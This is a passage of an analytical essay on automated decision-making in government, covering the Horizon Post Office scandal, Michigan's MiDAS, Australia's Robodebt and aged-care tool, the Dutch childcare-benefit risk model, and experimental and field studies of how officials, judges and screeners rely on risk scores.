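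As with computer matching, high overall accuracy did not show that a particular accusation was right. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, producing 144,000 accounts. If the software creates a serious false shortfall in one account out of 2,000, it does so 72 times a year while getting 99.95% of accounts right. If theft causes similar shortfalls just as often, half of the people under suspicion will be innocent.

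It is less certain how much of the scandal was due to over-trust. Juries deliberate in secret and many defendants pleaded guilty, so nobody can measure how much trust in computers contributed to the verdicts. The sub-postmasters often distrusted Horizon. Some Post Office employees probably believed in the system, but the organisation also had a commercial reason to defend it, and some of its staff and advisers knew of faults. The presumption helped the Post Office whatever its staff believed, because it let prosecutors rely on Horizon without first investigating it.

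### From the 2019 judgment to the Capture appeals

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court finally examined the software. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls many times. He had experts from both sides and access to Fujitsu's error records, which criminal defendants had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court.

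Individual appeals were slow, and many people were too ill, too frightened or too tired of courts to bring one. After a public outcry over a television drama about the case in January 2024, the government introduced a bill that overturned around 900 convictions at once, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. The Act came into force in May 2024 but did not change the rule of evidence. Parliament had very rarely set aside court verdicts in this way, and ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who really had stolen.

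Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and with compensation, and records that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained the fiction that the system's data were always accurate. He left the fuller account of who was responsible to a later volume.

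Older cases are still before the courts. Some branches used an accounting program called Capture on personal computers from 1992, before Horizon replaced it. In 2024 the consultants Kroll told the government there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture could have caused shortfalls. By May 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which refers possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts, had sent the Capture convictions of Steve Marston and the late Patricia Owen to the Court of Appeal. It had also referred the conviction of Gareth Snow, who had used another early system, the Automatic Payment Terminal, and was reviewing about 30 more cases.

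The Post Office contested all three appeals. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told a parliamentary committee in January that legislation should overturn such convictions together. He said that until then the Post Office had to follow the courts' rules and its duties as the original prosecutor. Computer Weekly reported that the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation called the opposition "inappropriate and harmful", and that one of its members, James Arbuthnot, found Railton's explanation unconvincing. An appeal court needs someone to test the evidence, but it is harder to see why that should be an organisation that publicly supports overturning the convictions.

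The Capture cases also bear on whether restoring section 69 would help, because prosecutors brought them in the 1990s, when it was still in force. A signed certificate vouching for the computer could satisfy the section, and if a defendant pleaded guilty, the court never considered whether it had been satisfied. The section did not require anyone to hand over records of the computer's faults.

In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall, who has represented sub-postmasters, and several computer scientists and lawyers proposed a different rule in a paper for the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on disputed computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors, its security checks and how the organisation managed changes to the software. If that disclosure was missing or showed a serious problem, the party would have to prove the evidence was reliable. A court could still easily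 accept an ordinary till receipt, but the Post Office would have had to produce Fujitsu's error log at the start of a prosecution.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption and which kinds of computer evidence a new rule should cover. It did not want every text message or breath test to need an expert witness. The presumption was still law when the consultation closed that April and appears to have remained so since.

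## Automated fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia, 2013–2026

Unlike the Post Office, which had to persuade a court that a sub-postmaster was dishonest, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could decide for itself whether a claimant was dishonest. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it often left that decision entirely to software. Australia's welfare agency began raising automated debts in 2016, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Both agencies spread wages evenly over periods in which people's earnings had varied, and treated the resulting figures as evidence against them.

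### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had obtained it by fraud. A fraud case typically went like this:

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's file with what employers had reported, such as her wages and her reason for leaving. A mismatch opened a fraud inquiry.
2. If the employer had reported wages only for a whole quarter, MiDAS divided the total evenly among the 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits from February then appeared to have earned wages while unemployed.
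3. The system sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and offered a list of answers. She had ten days to reply.
4. If she did not reply, or chose an answer that the program's rules treated as a sign of guilt, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

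Someone who had drawn $3,000 could therefore face a bill of $15,000 before interest.

Fraud meant that the claimant had misled the agency on purpose. The questionnaire was the only step that collected evidence of intent, since a difference between two wage figures doesn't show it. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency sent it to an old address or to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. According to Government Technology, MiDAS also reopened cases going back to 2007, and by September 2014 old cases made up a third of the agency's workload. Claimants who had since moved could be found to have committed fraud because they didn't answer a letter they never received.

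Michigan's auditor general reported in April 2016 that the state unemployment agency needed to better explain to people why it accused them of fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

### What the reviews and lawsuits found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS worked without human checks.

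Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that it had finished 14,454 of these reviews and overturned 6,872 findings, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. Having staff involved did little to correct this error if they worked from the same averaged figure.

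The cases staff handled may have differed from the rest, so comparing the two percentages does not reliably show what staff added. Reviewers reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers were slow to do. Some reversals therefore probably cleared people who had cheated, and the 47.5% figure cannot be read as the share of the accused who were innocent. It does show that the agency had accused thousands of people of fraud without adequate evidence.

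Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said that running a fully automated system this way had broken federal law. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 after claimants sued in federal court. In July 2022, claimants in another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, won a ruling from the state's highest court that a state agency may have to pay compensation if it violates someone's constitutional rights. The state settled that case for $20 million. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, and described the old system as designed to operate without human oversight.

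### Robodebt step by step

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the Tax Office receives annual income figures. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink and later became Services Australia, tried to compare the two. It tested the scheme on 2,600 people in 2015 and introduced it fully in 2016, according to ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time*.

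1. The department compared the income that employers had reported to the Tax Office with the income a recipient had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the figures differed, it wrote to her and asked her to confirm or correct the tax figure online.
3. If she did not respond, or gave no details of when she had earned the money, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. It recalculated her benefits as if she had earned that average every fortnight, and treated the difference as a debt.
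5. It sent her a debt notice, often with a 10% recovery fee.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year. She then loses her job, receives benefits for the other half and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates:

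(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 for each fortnight on benefits

450 × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the department claims A$5,850 from her, plus a A$585 fee. If she had just confirmed the tax figure, which was correct, she would have helped to create the debt.

Suppose another woman earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid her wages from Centrelink while receiving benefits for half of it. Her annual income is also A$26,000, but she really does owe A$5,850. Because the two women have the same annual total, the department could have distinguished them only by finding out when each was paid.

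Before Robodebt, a departmental compliance officer who received a mismatch could ask the recipient about it and, if necessary, use legal powers to get pay records from the employer. Robodebt removed most of these checks and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips that were several years old. A former employer might have closed or lost its records. Anyone who couldn't produce the evidence was charged a debt based on averaged income.

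At its peak in 2017, the scheme issued 20,000 notices a week without explaining how it calculated the debts. It eventually claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. By another count, the department used averaging to raise 507,000 debts, which is more than the number of people because one person could have several.

### Advice and rulings that did not stop it

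Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised in late 2014 that averaging did not appear to comply with it. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law would have to change. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal forward, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

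Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first tier struck down the use of averaging. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The department avoided a public ruling that might have applied to everyone by not challenging them at the next tier. It cancelled or recalculated the individual debt and kept sending notices to people in the same position.

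The department also persuaded the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017, that the scheme had a sound legal basis. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the scheme did not have one, and officials never had it finalized. The government paused the automated part of the scheme in November 2019, after the solicitor-general advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In May 2020 the government conceded that averaging was not a sufficient legal basis for a debt and estimated that it would refund A$721 million.

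Even then, recovery did not stop for everyone. Services Australia had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to sort them by hand, and the agency kept collecting each debt until staff reached it. The agency told the Ombudsman that its computer system could not easily freeze only the debts from this scheme. Australian agencies' 2007 guide had recommended an audit trail for every automated decision, and with a reliable one, staff could have identified these debts at once.

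In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action by paying A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers did not have when they first settled. The commission estimated the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, although ministers had introduced it to save money.

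### The 1990 data-matching Act

Robodebt very probably ran outside the safeguards of Australia's 1990 data-matching Act, which covered matching by tax file number. The department instead matched people by details such as name and date of birth, under voluntary guidelines.

It is less clear whether the exchange of data was otherwise lawful. Public Spectrum reports that the Royal Commission found the management of the data lax and in breach of legal requirements. The commission recommended that the government take legal advice on the whole exchange between the two agencies. The government promised to review its data-matching programmes, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

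The Act might not have prevented the false debts. It required an agency to write to a person and give them time to object, and Robodebt's first letter did much the same. Its requirement for reasonable procedures to confirm results would probably have helped more, since one payslip could disprove an averaged figure. The Privacy Commissioner would also have supervised the programme from outside the department.

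### How far over-trust explains the two schemes

The Royal Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission found removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. The commission also thought the system was extremely rigid because its rules stayed in place until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

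These findings do not establish automation bias, because when an agency sends a notice that no official has looked at, no official has followed the computer's output in place of their own judgement. Any over-trust must have come earlier, when managers decided they could do without an official's judgement. Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, takes this view. She compares Robodebt to giving a job to an underqualified employee and says people misjudged the limits of what the machine could do.

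Her comparison suits MiDAS better than Robodebt. Michigan's agency used a program to judge whether people had lied on purpose, which the program could not do. The Australian program correctly divided a year's income by 26, and a clerk working by hand would have reached the same false debt of A$5,850. The department's mistake was treating that average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which people can do without any special faith in computers.

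Money explains the missing checks better. If getting and reading one person's payslips took an official, say, an hour, checking 20,000 notices a week would need more than 500 full-time staff. The scheme's planners had expected to save about A$1.5 billion from 867,000 people, or about A$1,700 each, and the checks would have used up part of that. Averaging also produced debts that a proper check would have removed, so doing fewer checks made the scheme look more profitable.

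Robodebt lasted because officials concealed warnings that it was wrong. People who merely trust a system too much should change their minds when they learn that it is wrong, and Australian officials had legal advice from the start and tribunal rulings for years. Some of them probably did believe in the scheme, which had the reasonable aim of recovering overpayments and used averaging, as staff had sometimes done before. But that belief cannot explain why nobody finalised draft legal advice, or why officials chose not to challenge adverse rulings.

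There is less evidence of concealment in Michigan, and over-trust may have played a larger part there. The employees who helped decide the second group of cases may have accepted the averaged wages because the system presented them as facts. They may also have been following their agency's policy, or had too little time to call the employer. The review figures are consistent with all three explanations.

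The people who received the notices may also have over-trusted the computer. Someone who gets an official letter with an exact sum may assume the government is right and pay. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it would have kept many false debts from reaching the tribunal.

If over-trust was only a small part of the cause, putting a person back into the process will not fix most of the problem. Later versions of Robodebt gave staff a larger role, but the averaged debts were still unlawful. Even a sceptical official can do little about a wrong debt if he has neither payslips to check it against nor the authority to cancel it. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts more weight on an ethical culture and systems of accountability within institutions.

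### Software that shut out discretion

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit that automation. It also wanted agencies to tell people when a decision about them was automated and how to challenge it. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It said it would consider drafting a law for the framework and setting up the body.

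By then another automated system in Australia was already cancelling job seekers' payments unlawfully. Job seekers there have to complete activities such as applications and appointments to keep their payments. Parliament changed the rules in 2022 so that an official had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payment. Nobody added that step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically whenever someone recorded that a job seeker had failed to meet a requirement and had no reasonable excuse. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that 9,642 people unlawfully lost payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

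In these cases, an official decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, but did not then consider whether to cancel her payment, because the system had already cancelled it. The Ombudsman found that the software had constrained officials and led them to skip a decision the law required, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

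The problem seems to have been unintended. Those responsible for the system wrongly assumed that the people who drafted the new law knew how the software worked. The case is a better example than Robodebt of officials relying on a system without checking it. The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, began paying compensation and promised not to resume automatic cancellations until the system complied with the law.

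Agencies also apply the wrong rule without a new computer system. Centrelink had been assigning income to the wrong periods since 2003, using a different method from Robodebt's averaging, and became aware of the problem only in October 2020. According to The Mandarin's *Services Australia in ombud hotseat over unlawful income apportionment*, about 100,000 actual and potential debts needed to be recalculated.

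### Four agencies out of 23

Outsiders can check an automated system only if they know it exists. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions under a total of 64 statutes. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on the subject.

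The other 19 agencies may not have been hiding anything. The OAIC pointed out that an agency with authority to automate decisions may not use it, and it did not ask the agencies whether they did. It found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two. One was a regulator that said it used no artificial intelligence without human oversight, but calculated fees automatically in its online portal, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The regulator's statement could still be true, since a fee calculator applies fixed rules and few people would call it artificial intelligence. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision, from simple calculators to machine learning.

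Four agencies disclosed automated decisions: the Tax Office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. The health department still had problems despite its disclosure.

### An aged-care tool that assessors could not override

Since November 2025, Australia's health department has required assessors to use the Integrated Assessment Tool for older people seeking help at home. An assessor interviews the person and records their physical, mental and social needs. One algorithm then sets their funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. The eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, so a one-level mistake can cost someone A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

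The assessor could not change the result, even if she thought it clinically wrong. The government had gone against expert advice and removed assessors' power to override results, so that thousands of people in similar circumstances would get consistent ones. Consistency matters because assessors differ, and a family that argues well might otherwise get more support than one that does not. But consistency does little good if the scores are wrong. Experts had estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and no published evidence showed that anyone had compared those estimates with the care people turned out to need.

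The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. Some came from people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened and were then placed at a lower level. The number of requests is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy, because someone who gets too much help is unlikely to complain.

The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but in July the lower house had not yet passed it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That month, the government announced that assessors could refer wrong results to the department. It published some of the scoring rules on 6 October and announced a stronger form of review for certain decisions ten days later.

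The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He called the department's management of the system unreasonable and said the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he doubted whether referring errors to the department was enough, and that the consultations the government had cited concerned earlier versions of the tool. He wanted the law changed so that assessors could correct the results themselves, which the Senate's bill had evidently not yet achieved.

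Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. He recommended that independent experts do so, and the case for letting assessors override the algorithm depends partly on what they find. Overrides will improve the results only if assessors correct more errors than they introduce, and nobody has counted either. Letting assessors override only clear errors, and requiring a written reason each time, would keep most of the consistency and produce the missing figures.

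Ministers said they had listened, would consider the report carefully and would publish an independent review in the first half of 2027, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

### The disability-insurance law and the missing framework

Parliament had meanwhile allowed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. The government's bill let computer programs make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defined to include exercising discretion, making a judgement and forming a state of mind. Australia's 2004 principles had reserved such decisions for people. According to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a hostile account, the bill passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the lower house the next day, and became law on 20 August.

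Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the law would make automated decisions harder to review and that it needed much better safeguards against mistakes. The bill's title referred to securing the scheme for future generations, which is an argument about affordability, not about who should exercise judgement. Supporters of automation could fairly add that officials treat similar applicants differently. A program would treat them alike, but it can use only the information someone has entered, and two people with the same diagnosis may need very different help.

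No general law yet limits such provisions. In guidance for agencies, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) calls it good practice to require that people be told when a system has decided their case. It also suggests considering whether some functions, such as reviewing other decisions, should not be automated. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). This duty will help people learn that a system exists, but will not give an official the power to overrule it.

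In July 2026 the Australian government gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. It said it recognised the importance of fair, accurate and transparent decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed this but objected that nothing was yet binding three years after the Royal Commission.

On 7 September Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says it would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide a human override for high-risk ones and give people a right to fast review. She argued that the government's changes to aged care covered only results that were "clearly incorrect" and did nothing for other agencies. The bill was still before the lower house in November, and *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill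 2026* (2026), from the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, records no formal vote on it. Its prospects look poor, since OPAX lists five other bills by Chaney and the House has removed four of them from its agenda.

The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, published *Computer Says No* on 5 November. The report warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt and made eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent regulator with powers to investigate. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public on its framework in January 2025 but had still not said when it would publish a draft.

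## Risk scores with an official who decides, 2013–2023

Robodebt and MiDAS often sent out demands that no official had examined. From 2013, the Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, used a statistical model to pick out applications that looked wrong, but a member of staff examined each one before deciding. The office still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

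### How the Dutch model chose files

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. Paying first helps families but also makes cheating easier. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax office had already begun to concentrate on fraud in 2011, and that case led it to do so even more.

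The Dutch data protection authority investigated the model and set out how it worked in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which gave a value to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery.
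3. Each month the program scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. An application scored higher the more it resembled past incorrect ones.
4. Officials received the files with the highest scores. Staff described the cut-off in two ways, as the top 100 files or as every file above 0.8 plus the next highest.
5. An official checked the file, often after asking the parent for documents, and then approved or changed the payment.

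The director of the benefits division said the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the year ended. This was sensible because the system paid benefits in advance.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two possible answers were nine points apart. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. A foreign applicant's entitlement depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. In 2017 the tax office had told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In 2019 the director conceded that this statement was incorrect or incomplete.

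The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for how the office handled nationality data, Computable reported. The junior finance minister told parliament that the government accepted the authority's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

The official who received a flagged file could see the parent's nationality in it, but not which indicators had raised the file's score. So she could not tell whether the program had picked it because the nursery was 60 km from the parent's home, which she could ask about, or because the parent was foreign, which she should have ignored.

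An official who knows only that a computer suspects a file may keep looking until she finds a fault. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, calls over-reliance on a risk score a predictable result of deciding under pressure, and wants agencies to test both how accurate such tools are and how examiners use them. The Dutch office could have tested this by mixing randomly chosen files with the flagged ones, without telling officials which were which. If officials had found faults in equally sound files more often when they believed the computer had flagged them, that would have been good evidence of over-trust. Neither Amnesty nor the authority gives a figure for how often officials cleared a flagged file, so it is not known how far they deferred to the model.

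### How a small error became full repayment

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent paid late or not in full, or the childcare contract lacked a signature, the tax office could reclaim everything she had received. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

In an invented example, a parent on a low income has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €11,520, and she owes the remaining €480 but pays only €380. If the benefit were based on what the nursery received, she would be entitled to 96% of €11,900, or €11,424, and would have to return €96. Under the strict reading, she had to return all €11,520, 120 times as much. The rule was harshest on the poorest families because the state had paid the largest share of their costs.

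An official could also label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the office automatically recorded that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred her from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International found that the office used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The office also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, so it had a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was right.

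None of these rules depended on the model, so a parent whose file an official had picked at random would have faced the same demand. The model also probably did not select most of the victims. At 100 files a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 files in six years, but 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims by June 2021. The comparison is rough, because the office may have used the looser cut-off and not everyone who came forward had a valid claim.

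Officials also chose people to investigate without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Such searches were part of efforts to find organised fraud, and the data protection authority treated them separately from the model. The searches required only a database query and a belief that people of one nationality were likely to cheat together.

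The model still did harm of its own. It made foreign parents more likely to be investigated, and it could delay their payments while an official reviewed the file. If staff already examined foreign applicants more closely, they would have found more mistakes in those applications. Those files would then have entered the training data as incorrect applications, leading the model to give similar applications higher risk scores. This is a plausible risk of training on past decisions, but nobody has measured how large the effect was here.

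Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a person at the end of such a process reviews outputs that earlier choices have already shaped. This fits the Dutch case quite well. A careful official could have cleared a parent whose papers were in order. But for a parent who was €100 short, checking the file more carefully would only have confirmed the error that triggered full repayment. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission cited the risk of discrimination and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

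### Advice that fits what people already believe

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments on how people in the Netherlands respond to such advice. Participants made decisions about school teachers and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts.

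| Study | Participants | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | Algorithm against human expert | No greater deference to the algorithm |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | The same, with the teacher's ethnic background varied | No greater deference to the algorithm, but selective adherence |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | The design of study 2 | No greater deference to the algorithm and no selective adherence |

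Unlike Skitka's simulator experiments, these included a human adviser, and people treated human and automated advice much alike. They could have relied too heavily on both, so this similarity does not show that they gave the advice the right weight.

In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Following automated advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs is called selective adherence. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human as when it came from the algorithm. An agency that buys an accurate and neutral model may still get biased decisions if its staff accept unfavourable scores for some groups and question them for others.

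The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern, and with 1,345 participants, a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the study shortly after the benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. Civil servants may also differ from the public in training, or may have guessed what a study about algorithms and ethnicity was looking for. Repeating the study now that the scandal is older would help separate these explanations, but no such replication appears to have been published by 2026.

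Dutch police officers behaved in a related way in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining a recommendation made no difference to how much they trusted it. They tended not to follow recommendations that contradicted their intuition, which is the more informative result because agreement alone does not show reliance. This tendency protects the public when the computer is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a fair system can do little to correct an officer who is wrong.

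### Green and Chen on bail and loans

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then at Harvard, studied whether people can use risk scores well. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited people online to read profiles of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some participants saw a statistical model's prediction.

Participants who saw the model's prediction still did worse than the model alone. They could not tell how accurate the model was or how accurate they were. Seeing the prediction also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

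*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reported a larger experiment the same year, which added decisions about loans and tested several ways of presenting the score. Participants generally predicted better with a score than without one. But none of Green and Chen's presentations led participants to rely on the score more when it was accurate than when it was not. Green later drew on such results in a survey of policies that require human oversight.

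Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, with 2,140 lay participants, separated predicting a risk from deciding what to do about it. A judge may accurately predict that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and still have to decide whether that justifies jail. The experiment found that seeing a score changed how heavily people weighed risk. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to differences in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the government loan cases, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

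This effect is different from automation bias. Even when the score is correct and the participant understands it perfectly, she may give it too much weight relative to other goals because it is the only figure in front of her. Displaying the score would have made the loan programme more cautious without anyone voting for that change.

The participants were not judges or loan officers. They worked from short profiles, heard no arguments from lawyers and would never meet the people they assessed. Field data are needed to show whether professionals behave the same way.

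### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Screeners at a telephone hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computes for each report from public records about the family. The county expects an investigation for the highest scores, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

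For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. They found that screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so screeners were not simply ignoring it. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

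Santoro lists this tool among those that amount to delegated authority. The study does not support that description, at least for the tool's early years, because screeners kept using their own judgement. They could hear what the caller said, which was not an input to the model, and they could look up much of the family's history themselves. They therefore had reason to doubt a score that did not fit the call.

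Because the fault was an accident rather than an experiment, the reports it affected may have differed from the rest in other ways, and screeners might have disagreed with some of those scores even if the scores had been right. The result shows only that screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, not that they caught most of the errors.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. Screeners reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. The results on accuracy were less clear, so it is uncertain whether the smaller gap also meant better protection for children.

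The best recent evidence on child protection comes from a randomised trial in which Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave screeners a similar tool for some reports but not others. Children whose screeners had the tool later suffered fewer injuries that required hospital treatment. The screeners achieved this by becoming better at finding children in danger whatever the algorithm had predicted, not by following the score. This was perhaps because the tool summarised the family's history and left them more time to consider the caller's allegations. If so, a decision aid can be useful even to someone who often disagrees with it.

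### Judges who depart from the score

American judges have also kept much of their independence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, where courts receive a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. They found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But judges often departed from what the score implied and seemed to use it less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

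Many of these departures favoured young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they regard young offenders as less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than his score suggests may believe the score completely. Departures from a score are a poor measure of distrust because the judge is also deciding what the offender deserves, which the score doesn't measure.

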